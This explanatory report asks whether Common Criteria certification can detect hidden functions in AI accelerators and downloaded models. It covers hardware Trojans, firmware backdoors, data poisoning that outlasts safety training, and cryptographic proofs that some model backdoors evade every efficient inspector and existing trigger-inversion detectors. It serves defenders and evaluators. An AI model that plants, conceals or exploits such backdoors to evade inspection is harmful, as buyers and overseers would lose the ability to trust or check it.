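# Can security certification find hidden functions in AI chips and imported models?

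## What a certificate claims and what a hidden function is

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against written requirements and a public authority reviews the laboratory's work. The main international standard for information technology is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408). Governments use its certificates to decide which firewalls, routers and operating systems they may buy, and more than thirty countries recognise them, according to *SoK*, a former evaluator's study of how such evaluations fail (Patel, 2026). Buyers of AI chips, and of AI models that other people trained, would like similar assurance about hidden functions, which are behaviours that somebody deliberately built into a product without telling the buyer.

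Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid buys servers with AI accelerators, chips built for neural network arithmetic, from a foreign designer. It then downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can copy and run, to watch the control network for intruders. The company designed neither the chip nor the model, so before connecting them to anything important, it wants to know whether anyone has planted something in them.

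### From circuit design to converted model

A chip's designer usually buys some blocks of the circuit ready-made from other firms. Any of those firms can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, and so can the foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NIST Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* reports that many design companies use offshore foundries to save money. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a Trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor into it or extract information.

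Some of these changes would act slowly. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that one firm designs a chip and tests it after manufacture, while a hostile foundry or circuit-block supplier alters the circuit before fabrication. The alteration is meant to make the multiply-accumulate units, which do most of a neural network's arithmetic, wear out early. If it works, the chip passes the designer's tests and starts making errors later, at the customer's site.

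The firmware and the driver come next. Firmware is low-level software stored on the card, and the driver is the software through which the operating system uses the card. A hidden function in either could be a remote-access channel or an off switch. The vendor could add it after purchase, because the vendor keeps updating both for as long as the card is in service.

The model has a supply chain of its own, which starts with training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes how an attacker can "poison" the data with examples that tie a particular input to a chosen response. One of its examples, a poisoned intrusion detector that lets through any traffic carrying a secret mark, closely fits the grid company. The attacker may need to alter very little data. In one experiment covered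 in the report, altering 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data produced effects that outlasted later safety training for three of the four goals tested. The attacker also doesn't need to work at the company that trains the model. Large datasets are often stored in pieces on many web servers, and somebody who buys an expired domain can serve altered data from an address that developers still trust.

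Someone with access to the finished weights can change them directly instead of tampering with the data. Others can tamper with the model artefact, the bundle of files the model arrives in. Besides the weights, it contains configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process), prompt templates and sometimes program code. That code may be ordinary malware that runs when the company loads the model, and an altered template could insert an extra instruction into every request. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in the architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that use the weights.

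Finally, someone has to convert the model to run on the chip. Conversion typically rounds the weights to fewer digits and rearranges the operations to suit the hardware, so a test of the original file does not cover the converted one. Whoever converts the model can also make changes of their own. *HAMLOCK* (2025) considers a customer who sends an already infected model to a malicious manufacturer for conversion. The manufacturer's hardware Trojan supplies the part of the attack that the model lacks, so an examiner who received only the model or only the chip would have only part of the attack.

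*HAMLOCK* covers custom chips for small devices, where the manufacturer knows which model the chip will run. The maker of a mass-market accelerator does not know this, so using the same scheme against the grid company would require someone with access to the chip to cooperate with someone with access to the model. Researchers have already studied similar cooperation within chip production. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a metric for how severe a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages work together.

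### Flaws, backdoors and unwelcome functions

If the company's model lets an intruder through, the cause may be an accident or a backdoor. Neural networks pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and Reese and colleagues found that outsiders may be able to exploit these "natural" Trojans just as they would a planted one. A backdoor is a hidden function that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, the trigger, occurs. The symptoms can be identical, and the two cases differ in whether somebody intended the flaw, which the weights do not record.

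However, a hidden function doesn't need a trigger. The circuit that wears out early has none, and firmware that copied the company's data abroad from the first day wouldn't have one either.

Vendors also announce some functions that buyers would rather not have. In AI hardware, the obvious example is location reporting. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a server at a known location sends the accelerator a message, the accelerator answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the message cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away.

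Nvidia, whose chips are at the centre of the argument over exports to China, has built software of this kind. It presented the software as an optional service that customers install to monitor fleets of chips. An agent program streams measurements to Nvidia's cloud and, according to Nvidia's developer site, checks the chips by attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographic statement of which hardware, firmware or software it is running. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will now require certain overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would make location verification mandatory, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb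 semiconductor smuggling*.

A foreign grid operator may object to all this, but the tool is not a hidden function, because Nvidia has described it in public. The same code would be a hidden function if it shipped inside the firmware and nobody told the buyer. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia goes further and states that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Certification exists because buyers do not always want to rely on a vendor's word about its own product.

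### Who does what in an evaluation

To apply for a certificate, the accelerator's vendor would first define what it wants evaluated, called the target of evaluation. Common Criteria (2022), the opening volume of the current standard, allows the target to be a whole product, several products or part of one, and gives an integrated circuit as an example. Everything outside the target is "operational environment", which the evaluators assume to be in order and do not examine. The vendor could include the card's start-up checks and firmware updates in the target and leave out the arithmetic units. The volume does not forbid evaluating only part of a product, but it warns against presenting this as an evaluation of the whole.

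The vendor then writes the security target, the document that sets out the threats the product should counter and the requirements the vendor claims it meets. The vendor often takes these from a protection profile, a published set of requirements for a category of products, such as network devices. The vendor also prepares design documents and instructions for use.

The vendor then chooses and pays a laboratory to evaluate the product. The evaluators follow the vendor's instructions to set up the product in its evaluated configuration, the exact settings to which the certificate will apply. They run tests, look for vulnerabilities and write a technical report, which a national scheme reviews before the certificate is issued. The security target and a certification report are public, but the laboratory's technical report is confidential. According to Patel, the process takes months to years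 and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, runs from 1 to 7 and grades how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. Buyers easily misread it as a grade of the product's security, but a vendor can earn a high level for modest claims. The United States has dropped these levels and instead requires each product to match its protection profile with nothing added or left out.

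Common Criteria defines attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability, which depends on the attacker's expertise and resources and on the time available. Evaluations based on protection profiles assume an attacker of "basic" potential, whom Patel describes as having limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. That is a reasonable description of an outsider probing a finished product, but a poor one of a foundry that has the full layout, or of a model's trainer who planted the trigger and so doesn't need to search for it.

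Common Criteria also tells buyers to check that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their premises and systems meet its assumptions, and that their staff follow the instructions. If any of these checks fails, they cannot rely on the assurance. The grid company may well fail the first check. If the security target deals with strangers who tamper with firmware updates, and the company is worried about the firm that writes the updates, the certificate doesn't address its concern.

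The certificate is evidence that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not cover the next firmware release, other settings or features outside the scope of the evaluation, and it does not show that the product has no vulnerabilities.

Common Criteria defines a vulnerability narrowly, as a weakness that someone can use to violate the product's security functional requirements. Under that definition, a Trojan that corrupts the accelerator's arithmetic on a chosen day is not a vulnerability if it violates none of those requirements.

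### When the author of the documents is the suspect

The Common Criteria standard lists "intentional addition of malicious code" among the sources of vulnerabilities, along with poor design and accidental errors. It suggests testing the product and examining its design and the physical security of the site where the vendor develops it.

The difficulty is that much of the evaluators' evidence, including the design documents and often the results of earlier tests, comes from the vendor. Patel describes an evaluation as checking whether a device matches a set of documents, which is a good way to catch carelessness. If the security target lists twelve encryption options and the device offers nine, the evaluator will notice. But the evaluator has nothing to compare when no document mentions a behaviour and it appears only for an input that no test includes.

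Honest vendors have this problem too. For instance, the circuit that supplies a product's random numbers is often part of silicon licensed from another company. Patel reports that the vendor cannot document this circuit and the supplier will not, so a single security target covers the work of two or three firms. Such a vendor can sign every page in good faith and still ship a chip with a Trojan that the foundry inserted.

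An evaluation is less likely to find a hidden function if the vendor is dishonest, but it still might. Evaluators handle a real device and run their own tests, and the vendor must keep false documents consistent through months of questions. But the vendor also set the boundary of the evaluation target and chose the laboratory. Patel's account draws on published records and one evaluator's experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how often evaluations go wrong. Whatever that rate is, the procedure makes evaluators depend on the vendor's evidence.

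### Behaviour that nobody wrote

All of this assumes that somebody could describe how the product behaves. In ordinary software, the rules are written in the code, such as a rule to block packets from a particular address. A reviewer can find a malicious rule by reading the code, though they may overlook it among a million lines.

A neural network has no such text. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a second list *b* and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*, which gives *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The next layer does the same with the result. Training makes many small adjustments to *W* and *b*, each bringing the output a little closer to the outputs in the training examples. A person can read the code that does the multiplying, but the behaviour depends on the learned numbers. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI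 announced in 2019, already had 1.5 billion of them. Nobody chose them one by one, and the rule about the packet need not be stored in any particular place among them. Reese and colleagues call data "a new coding mechanism" because developers of spam filters, for example, used to write rules and now supply examples.

Certification relies on material that people can read and list. Evaluators who need more than a vendor's description can ask for what Common Criteria calls the implementation representation, such as a program's source code or the drawing a factory uses to build the hardware. The nearest equivalent for a model is its weights file. The grid company already has the complete file, but reading it all would tell its engineers almost nothing about what the model will do.

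Writing security requirements raises the same problem. A protection profile can list permitted encryption methods, and the evaluator can test each one. Patel points out that a learned component has no such list, that its version changes whenever its weights do, and that people discover its characteristic failures instead of specifying them in advance. He considers it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert. The company can use a cryptographic checksum to confirm that its copy of the model matches the publisher's file bit for bit, but if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model, the copy has it too.

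## What the certification texts ask an evaluator to examine

The Common Criteria standard divides an evaluation into classes of work, four of which could reveal a hidden function: development (ADV), where evaluators study the design; life-cycle support (ALC), which covers how the vendor builds and delivers the product; tests (ATE); and vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). Each class contains numbered components of increasing strictness, and an EAL is a fixed selection of them. The table shows what each level adds.

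| Level | New design evidence | Testing | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic interface specification and manuals | Laboratory tests against the specification | None named; evaluators search public sources for possible flaws |
| EAL2 | Basic design and security architecture | Laboratory also confirms a sample of the vendor's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Architectural design | Tests also follow the basic design | Basic |
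| EAL4 | Source code or circuit description | As EAL3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design | Tests follow individual modules | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | More rigorous coverage | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and formal high-level design | Tests follow the implementation; laboratory confirms all the vendor's results | High |

These are the levels in the 2022 text. ISO, the international standards body, has since published a new edition of the volume that contains them (ISO, 2026), but the newest American profile discussed below still relies on the 2022 version.

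Suppose the firmware on the grid company's accelerator contains an undocumented command. The firmware normally checks the vendor's digital signature before it installs an update, but it skips the check if a management message carries a secret value. This is a backdoor, with the secret value as its trigger. An evaluator's chance of finding it depends mainly on what the vendor has to hand over.

### From interface lists to source code

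At EAL1, evaluators work from the manuals and a basic functional specification, which describes the interfaces through which people and other devices use the product. They may not need the vendor's help. A vendor that wants to hide a command can leave it out of the specification, and only a test that happened to trigger the command would expose the omission.

Design documents, which explain what each part of the product does, first appear at EAL2 and become more detailed at EAL3. But the firmware needs a message handler even without a hidden function, so the vendor can describe the handler truthfully and omit the hidden branch. An attentive evaluator might notice an inconsistency, such as a stored value that no documented function uses, but only if the vendor's own description includes that value.

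EAL4 is the first level at which the vendor must give evaluators the implementation representation, which here means the firmware's source code and the chip's circuit description. An evaluator who reads the message handler at this level can see the extra branch.

The vendor supplies the code for all of the security functionality, but Common Criteria bases the EAL4 analysis on only a subset of it, so evaluators may not read all of it. "Security functionality" also covers only the parts of the product that enforce the requirements in the security target. The message handler is included because it guards the updates. The accelerator's multiply-accumulate units probably are not, because they enforce none of those requirements. If someone altered the circuit description of those units, evaluators might never receive it. If a foundry altered the circuit later, the description would not show the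 change.

Above EAL4, vendors must also make the product easier to analyse. EAL5 requires well-structured internals and semi-formal design descriptions, which use a fixed notation instead of free prose. EAL6 requires internals of minimal complexity and a complete mapping between the implementation representation and the design. This mapping may be the standard's best requirement for finding undocumented code, because a routine with no counterpart in the design should stand out. However, the vendor prepares the mapping and could label a secret branch as "message handling".

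EAL6 is the first level to require formal mathematics, in the form of a model of selected security policies. One policy might be that the firmware changes only after a valid signature check. A proof that the design obeys this policy covers every possible message, including the one with the secret value, whereas testing can't cover them all. The proof would fail if the vendor included the command in the formal design. If the vendor left it out, the proof would succeed for a design that differs from the shipped firmware, and the evaluators would have to catch the difference through the mapping and the tests. The proof also wouldn't cover policies that nobody selected, such as one requiring correct arithmetic.

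Few makers of large products are likely to reach the higher assurance levels. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line, and EAL7 as practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. A small chip that stores keys might qualify for EAL7, but a data-centre accelerator, with its firmware and thousands of arithmetic units, seems unlikely to.

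### Development sites, tests and attacks

Life-cycle evidence is most useful against an employee acting without the vendor's approval. From EAL3, the vendor must control who can authorise changes and must identify the security measures that protect development. EAL4 also requires well-defined development tools, and EAL5 brings those tools under the same version control as the product. An engineer acting alone would have to get past these controls to add the command to the firmware, and would probably leave a record. But if the vendor's management wanted the command, its staff could add it while following every procedure.

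According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a testing laboratory's summary of the revised standard, the 2022 text added a family of requirements, ALC_TDA, on whether the development process can be trusted. No evaluation assurance level (EAL) includes it, so a buyer who wants this evidence has to look for ALC_TDA by name.

To test the update mechanism, the evaluators would send the accelerator an unsigned update, watch the firmware reject it and record a pass. The verdict would be correct for that update, but the update would not contain the secret value, so the test would not show how the firmware responds to it. According to Patel, evaluators spend most of their day on tests like this, attempting something forbidden and checking that the product refuses it. If the refusal happens on an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed but not why.

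Higher EALs require more complete testing, but Patel explains that in evaluations graded by EAL, the vendor writes the test plan and the evaluators measure its coverage against the vendor's own functional specification. Coverage can therefore be complete even if no one tests an interface that the specification omits.

When a protection profile prescribes the tests, evaluators check one requirement at a time, so they can miss behaviour that appears only when two ordinary settings are combined. They also cannot trigger some failures from outside the product, such as the breakdown of a random-number source, so they may have to test a build that the vendor has modified to make those failures happen. A dishonest vendor could leave a hidden command out of that build.

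The prescribed tests are public, and Patel recommends that vendors run them on their own products before the laboratory does. This is sensible advice for an honest vendor, but a dishonest one could use the tests to choose a trigger that none of them contains.

In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluator tries to break the product. In evaluations based on protection profiles, the evaluator searches public sources for known vulnerabilities, then runs penetration tests on any that the search leads them to suspect. The search will not find a backdoor that only its author knows about, because the backdoor has no public record. It will also miss the known flaws of a software library if the vendor has not disclosed that the firmware contains that library, because the evaluator will not know to look them up.

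The analysis has a better chance of finding a hidden function at the higher EALs. From EAL4, evaluators use the source code in their analysis, and at EAL6 and EAL7 the product must withstand attackers with high attack potential. An expert looking for a way around the signature check would read the code that performs it, and might well find the secret branch. But no step in the methodology can guarantee that evaluators will find an unknown flaw, so in Patel's view the result depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time they have left. Researchers later found the ROCA flaw in chips whose evaluations had claimed resistance to high attack potential.

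Patel sorts evaluation failures into nine classes. He traces seven to decisions a product team could have made differently, such as claiming features copied from an older product's documents. He attributes the other two, the limited search for vulnerabilities and the certification of a frozen version, to the evaluation model itself. His remedies for the seven classes are cheap, and many would help the grid company indirectly, because accurate documents and a full list of components give evaluators more to check, but they depend on the vendor wanting its documents to be accurate.

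### Exact conformance and recognition abroad

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, requires a product to match its protection profile, a rule it calls exact conformance. A vendor may choose only among the options the profile allows. According to the foreword to the Common Criteria standard, an evaluation may not exceed the scope of its claims.

This prevents a vendor from dropping an awkward requirement and lets buyers compare products in the same category. It also limits what a certificate can cover. If the grid company persuaded a vendor to have its source code reviewed for hidden functions, the laboratory could not count the review towards a certificate unless the profile called for one. The company could still commission the review separately, and Patel gives vendors similar advice when they face attackers of more than basic potential.

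Much of the world still grades by EAL, but the European Union also has its own scheme based on Common Criteria, the EUCC, which the European Commission established by regulation in 2024. The EUCC offers certificates at two levels. "Substantial" covers the two lowest grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 and above. This division is useful for assessing hidden functions because AVA_VAN.3 is the grade required at EAL4, where the evaluator also gets access to source code, so a "substantial" certificate gives a buyer no reason to think that anyone outside the vendor has read the code.

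The international arrangement under which countries recognise one another's certificates covers only evaluations up to EAL2, which is below that line, and those against "collaborative" protection profiles, which vendors, laboratories and governments write jointly. A country may accept a foreign EAL5 certificate in full under another agreement, but this arrangement obliges it to recognise only the part up to EAL2. So if the grid company's government relies on this arrangement alone, it need not recognise a foreign laboratory's review of the source code, which is the work most likely to have exposed the command.

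Patel considers the American and European approaches different in method and leaves open whether they will converge. American evaluations, which require exact conformance, are easier to compare with one another than European ones, which instead use EALs to grade how deeply a product is examined. Graded depth is more useful to a buyer worried about hidden functions, but only if the vendor chooses a high level and includes the parts that matter in the evaluation.

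### Profiles that could cover an accelerator

The grid company is buying servers, and a current American profile covers servers. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) lists graphics processing units among a platform's typical components. An accelerator card normally cannot host an operating system by itself, so it would presumably be evaluated as part of a server. The target of evaluation is the hardware and firmware needed to host the customer's software. It excludes that software, which NIAP calls tenant software. The AI model would run as tenant software, so this evaluation would not examine it.

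Some of the threats in the profile sound like the company's own worries. They include compromised firmware updates, attackers who establish themselves permanently in the firmware, and attackers who activate dormant subsystems. But NIAP assumes that the hardware components were "non-hostile" when the manufacturer assembled the platform, that the developers and everyone else involved in the build are not hostile, and that nobody has compromised the manufacturer's main signing key. All the platform's other security checks depend on a small set of hardware, firmware and keys called its roots of trust. NIAP assumes that these are free of malicious capabilities "as their integrity cannot be verified".

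These assumptions exclude from the evaluation every hidden function that the designer, a component supplier or the foundry might have planted. NIAP makes them because a platform cannot protect itself during its own development, which is true, and every profile must assume something. If a laboratory found the undocumented update command, it would surely treat it as a flaw, because an outsider who learned the secret value could install malicious firmware. But the laboratory would have no duty to look for commands that the developers had hidden on purpose.

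A vendor could also certify a much smaller part of the accelerator. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) comes from an international group that includes Google, Samsung, testing laboratories and the American and British schemes. It covers an embedded component that stores and uses keys and other sensitive data for the device around it. In an accelerator, this could be the block that holds the chip's identity key and signs its attestations. A certificate would give the grid company some assurance that outsiders cannot easily steal the key or load unauthorised firmware into the block. It would not cover the matrix-multiplication circuits, which lie outside the component.

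The examination is also shallow. The profile uses the lowest grade of development, testing and vulnerability components, as EAL1 does, so under its general requirements evaluators do not receive the design documents of EAL2 or the source code of EAL4. The more specific test activities are in a separate supporting document. DSC-iTC's *SD DSC V2.0*, written for the previous version of the profile, explains that mandatory supporting documents are binding on evaluations within their scope, and that countries recognise the resulting certificates under the international arrangement.

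DSC-iTC makes much the same assumption as NIAP, that the vendor supplies a root of trust "free of intentionally malicious capabilities". NIAP allows a server's vendor to leave a security component out of the server evaluation if the component already has a certificate under the DSC-iTC profile. The grid company could then hold one certificate for the server and another for its security component, although both evaluations had assumed that the root of trust was harmless.

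Smartcard chips face stricter examination. European chip makers certify them against the Security IC Platform Protection Profile of 2014, which requires EAL4 with the strongest grade of vulnerability analysis and stricter security at development and production sites. An accelerator's vendor could seek a similar evaluation for a small security block. To cover the whole chip, the vendor would have to prepare evidence for a far larger circuit that it replaces every few years.

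If the grid company finds an accelerator on a list of certified products, it should therefore read the boundary in the public security target before looking at the level. Patel cites a security target whose revision history records that the vendor expanded the boundary during the evaluation in response to the certifier's comments, so reviewers sometimes object when a vendor draws it too narrowly.

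### Drafting a requirement that a model has no backdoor

Patel's question of what a security requirement for a classifier should assert comes up again with the company's other purchase, the intrusion detector. In the style of a protection profile, such a requirement might read, "The model shall contain no backdoor." The profile must also include a test activity, which specifies what the evaluator does and what counts as a pass.

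The word "backdoor" is the first difficulty because it implies intent, which the weights do not show. A requirement that left out intent and said only that no pattern in the network traffic may ever make the detector label an attack as harmless would be too strict. Detectors without a backdoor also make mistakes, and a determined outsider can often find inputs that cause them, so a laboratory would have to fail nearly every detector on the market.

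The requirement could allow the detector to miss at most 1 per cent of attacks. The evaluator would then run 10,000 recorded attacks and fail the model if it missed more than 100. This is a proper test activity, and two laboratories could repeat it with the same result. However, a model with a backdoor would pass as easily as one without a backdoor unless some of the recorded attacks contained the trigger.

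Adding random inputs would hardly help. If the trigger is eight particular bytes in a fixed position, a random input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of containing it, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. A laboratory that tried a billion random inputs would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting the trigger.

A profile could instead name a detection tool and require evaluators to fail any model that scores above a set threshold. Evaluators could certainly do this, but the certificate would then show only that the model had not exceeded the tool's threshold. Its value would depend on how often the tool misses backdoors, including types its designers did not foresee. A profile's tests also have to be public, so a hostile trainer could run the tool privately and adjust the model until it passed.

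The last option is for evaluators to examine how the developer made the model, much as they do for other products under the ALC class. They could ask where the training data came from, who could change it, and whether the delivered file matches the one that left the training cluster. I think this is the most workable version of the requirement, since evaluators can check records and access controls, and these would make it harder for an outsider to poison the data.

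It works less well for an open-weight model, whose publisher may take no part in the evaluation and has no obligation to open its records. If the publisher is the suspect, the evaluators would be relying on its own records.

Whichever version the author chose, the verdict would no longer apply once the company retrained the detector on its own traffic, which it might do every month. Patel describes a milder form of this problem in ordinary software. When a vendor releases a security patch, the operator can either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. NIAP's server profile assumes that administrators install updates, so an operator who does so may soon be running firmware that is not listed on the certificate.

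Certification schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to a slightly changed product. With conventional code, evaluators can look at which lines the vendor changed and judge whether they affect security. Retraining can change almost every weight in a model by a small amount, and evaluators cannot tell from the size of the changes how the model's behaviour has changed. For software that changes constantly, Patel considers certifying the process that produces each version and examining samples of the output. For a model, this approach would again depend on the developer's records. He also mentions early work on keeping certificates current for learned systems.

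### The legal effect of a certificate in the EU

European law gives some certificates for AI systems a legal effect. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. These requirements fit a firm that builds a detector on a downloaded model that somebody else has poisoned. They fit less well if the supplier of the finished system planted the backdoor, because the supplier is hardly an unauthorised third party to its own product.

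The grid company's detector may fall outside these rules. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that helped to control the grid would more likely qualify as high-risk.

Under Article 42(2), authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it holds a certificate under a European cybersecurity scheme whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. This presumption of conformity extends only as far as the certificate covers those requirements, so a certificate for the server's firmware would not create a presumption that the model is free of poisoning. For that, the security target would need a requirement about poisoned models and a test that a laboratory could carry out, and whoever drafted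 them would have to choose among the same unsatisfactory options.

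## Mathematical results on what testing and inspection can show

A protection profile with the requirement "the model shall contain no backdoor" would need a test that catches every backdoor. Cryptographers have studied whether such a test can exist, but a counting argument alone answers part of the question.

### Counting inputs

Trying every possible trigger works when there are few of them. A 16-bit trigger has 65,536 possible values, which a computer can try in moments, but each extra bit doubles the number. A laboratory that tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try every possible value of an eight-byte trigger in the grid company's network traffic.

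Language models have even more possible triggers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token phrases, and the same laboratory would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to test them all. Most of those phrases are gibberish, so an evaluator who assumed the trigger was a natural sentence could test far fewer. But the evaluator wouldn't know the trigger's length, or whether it was a phrase at all.

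Laboratories therefore test a sample. If a detector fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* random tests without a failure, a laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If the company's detector caught all of 10,000 randomly chosen attacks, the company could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 10,000.

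The rule holds only if future inputs come from the same population as the tests. That is a fair assumption for accidental errors, but an intruder who knows the trigger will send it every time. The intruder would get in at the first attempt even if the laboratory's estimate were correct for random inputs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An evaluator who has a model's weights can inspect them as well as run tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any inspection could find every backdoor. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans, and the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The key produces a separate trigger for each application,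 so an evaluator has no single phrase or pattern to look for.

Their definition of "undetectable" compares two ways of training a model, one honest and one that plants a backdoor. Both involve random choices, so each can produce many different models. An inspector receives a model and has to say which procedure produced it. If *A* is the inspector's method, *h* an honest model and *h̃* a backdoored one, the backdoor is undetectable when

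|Pr[*A*(*h*) = alarm] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = alarm]| is negligible

for every efficient *A*. In other words, the inspector raises the alarm almost as often for honest models as for backdoored ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*.

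The definition has two main strengths, depending on the inspector's access. With query access, the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. With full access, the inspector also sees the architecture and every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model and that an inspector who can only query the model can't detect it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them, including the digital signatures that protect the accelerator's firmware updates. The inspector would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original. However, someone who reads the network itself may be able to see that it contains a backdoor.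 The grid company has the weights, so this theorem doesn't show whether the company could find one.

The result for full access is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, then trains only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. They also proved a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

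The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The ReLU result assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to tell whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates.

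A scanner that reliably found such backdoors could also solve one of these problems. For example, a codebreaker might want to know whether a long list of numbers is pure noise or noise with a faint hidden pattern. She could use the numbers as a network's random weights, train the rest of the network normally and run the scanner. If the scanner flagged the network, the numbers would contain the pattern. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can solve this problem. The argument applies to every efficient scanner, including those not yet invented, but it would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the problem.

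The full-access result also weakens the most promising version of the no-backdoor requirement, in which evaluators examine how the developer trained the model. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an evaluator who checked the code and data would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. They consider the problem much harder when the client hires the trainer for its expertise and so cannot prescribe the algorithm.

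The company's monthly retraining may not erase a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can convert any network into one that behaves identically but that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change. They left open whether their full-access backdoors can also be made to survive retraining.

Those backdoors also have weaknesses for an attacker. Anyone who sees one ordinary input next to its triggered version can work out how to trigger the backdoor on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can fool the lattice-based version at least as effectively as the trainer who holds it. But the attack doesn't need rare skills, since *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version built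 with ordinary scientific software.

### How close the theorems come to models in use

A network with one random hidden layer is much simpler than a modern intrusion detector, let alone a language model. Later papers have extended the full-access result to more realistic networks, though each extension involves a trade-off.

The theorem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) applies to any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A developer might do this honestly, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem requires a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, and the version for language models also requires a way of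 hiding messages in ordinary text.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider obfuscation of this kind far too inefficient to use. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model. A buyer could refuse any obfuscated model, whether or not it had a backdoor.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, brought the sparse PCA result closer to practice by extending it to already trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as most language models. They tested three architectures on three collections of small images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, the trigger worked at least 93 per cent of the time on average with every architecture. On a collection of traffic signs with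 43 classes, it worked 61 to 75 per cent of the time.

They then tested three existing detectors that use trigger inversion, which means searching backwards from a suspicious output for an input that would reliably cause it. They scored each detector by the absolute difference between its rates of correct and false alarms, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The average score was 0.12.

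The proof behind these experiments describes what happens as the network's layers grow ever wider, and gives no figure for how hard detection is in a network of a particular size. It also compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added, because nobody can write down the full range of weights that honest training might produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy clean model, since it gives the same answers as the original on almost every input. That is reasonable for a detector meant only to find backdoors, but a cautious buyer who could recognise the noise might reject both models, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

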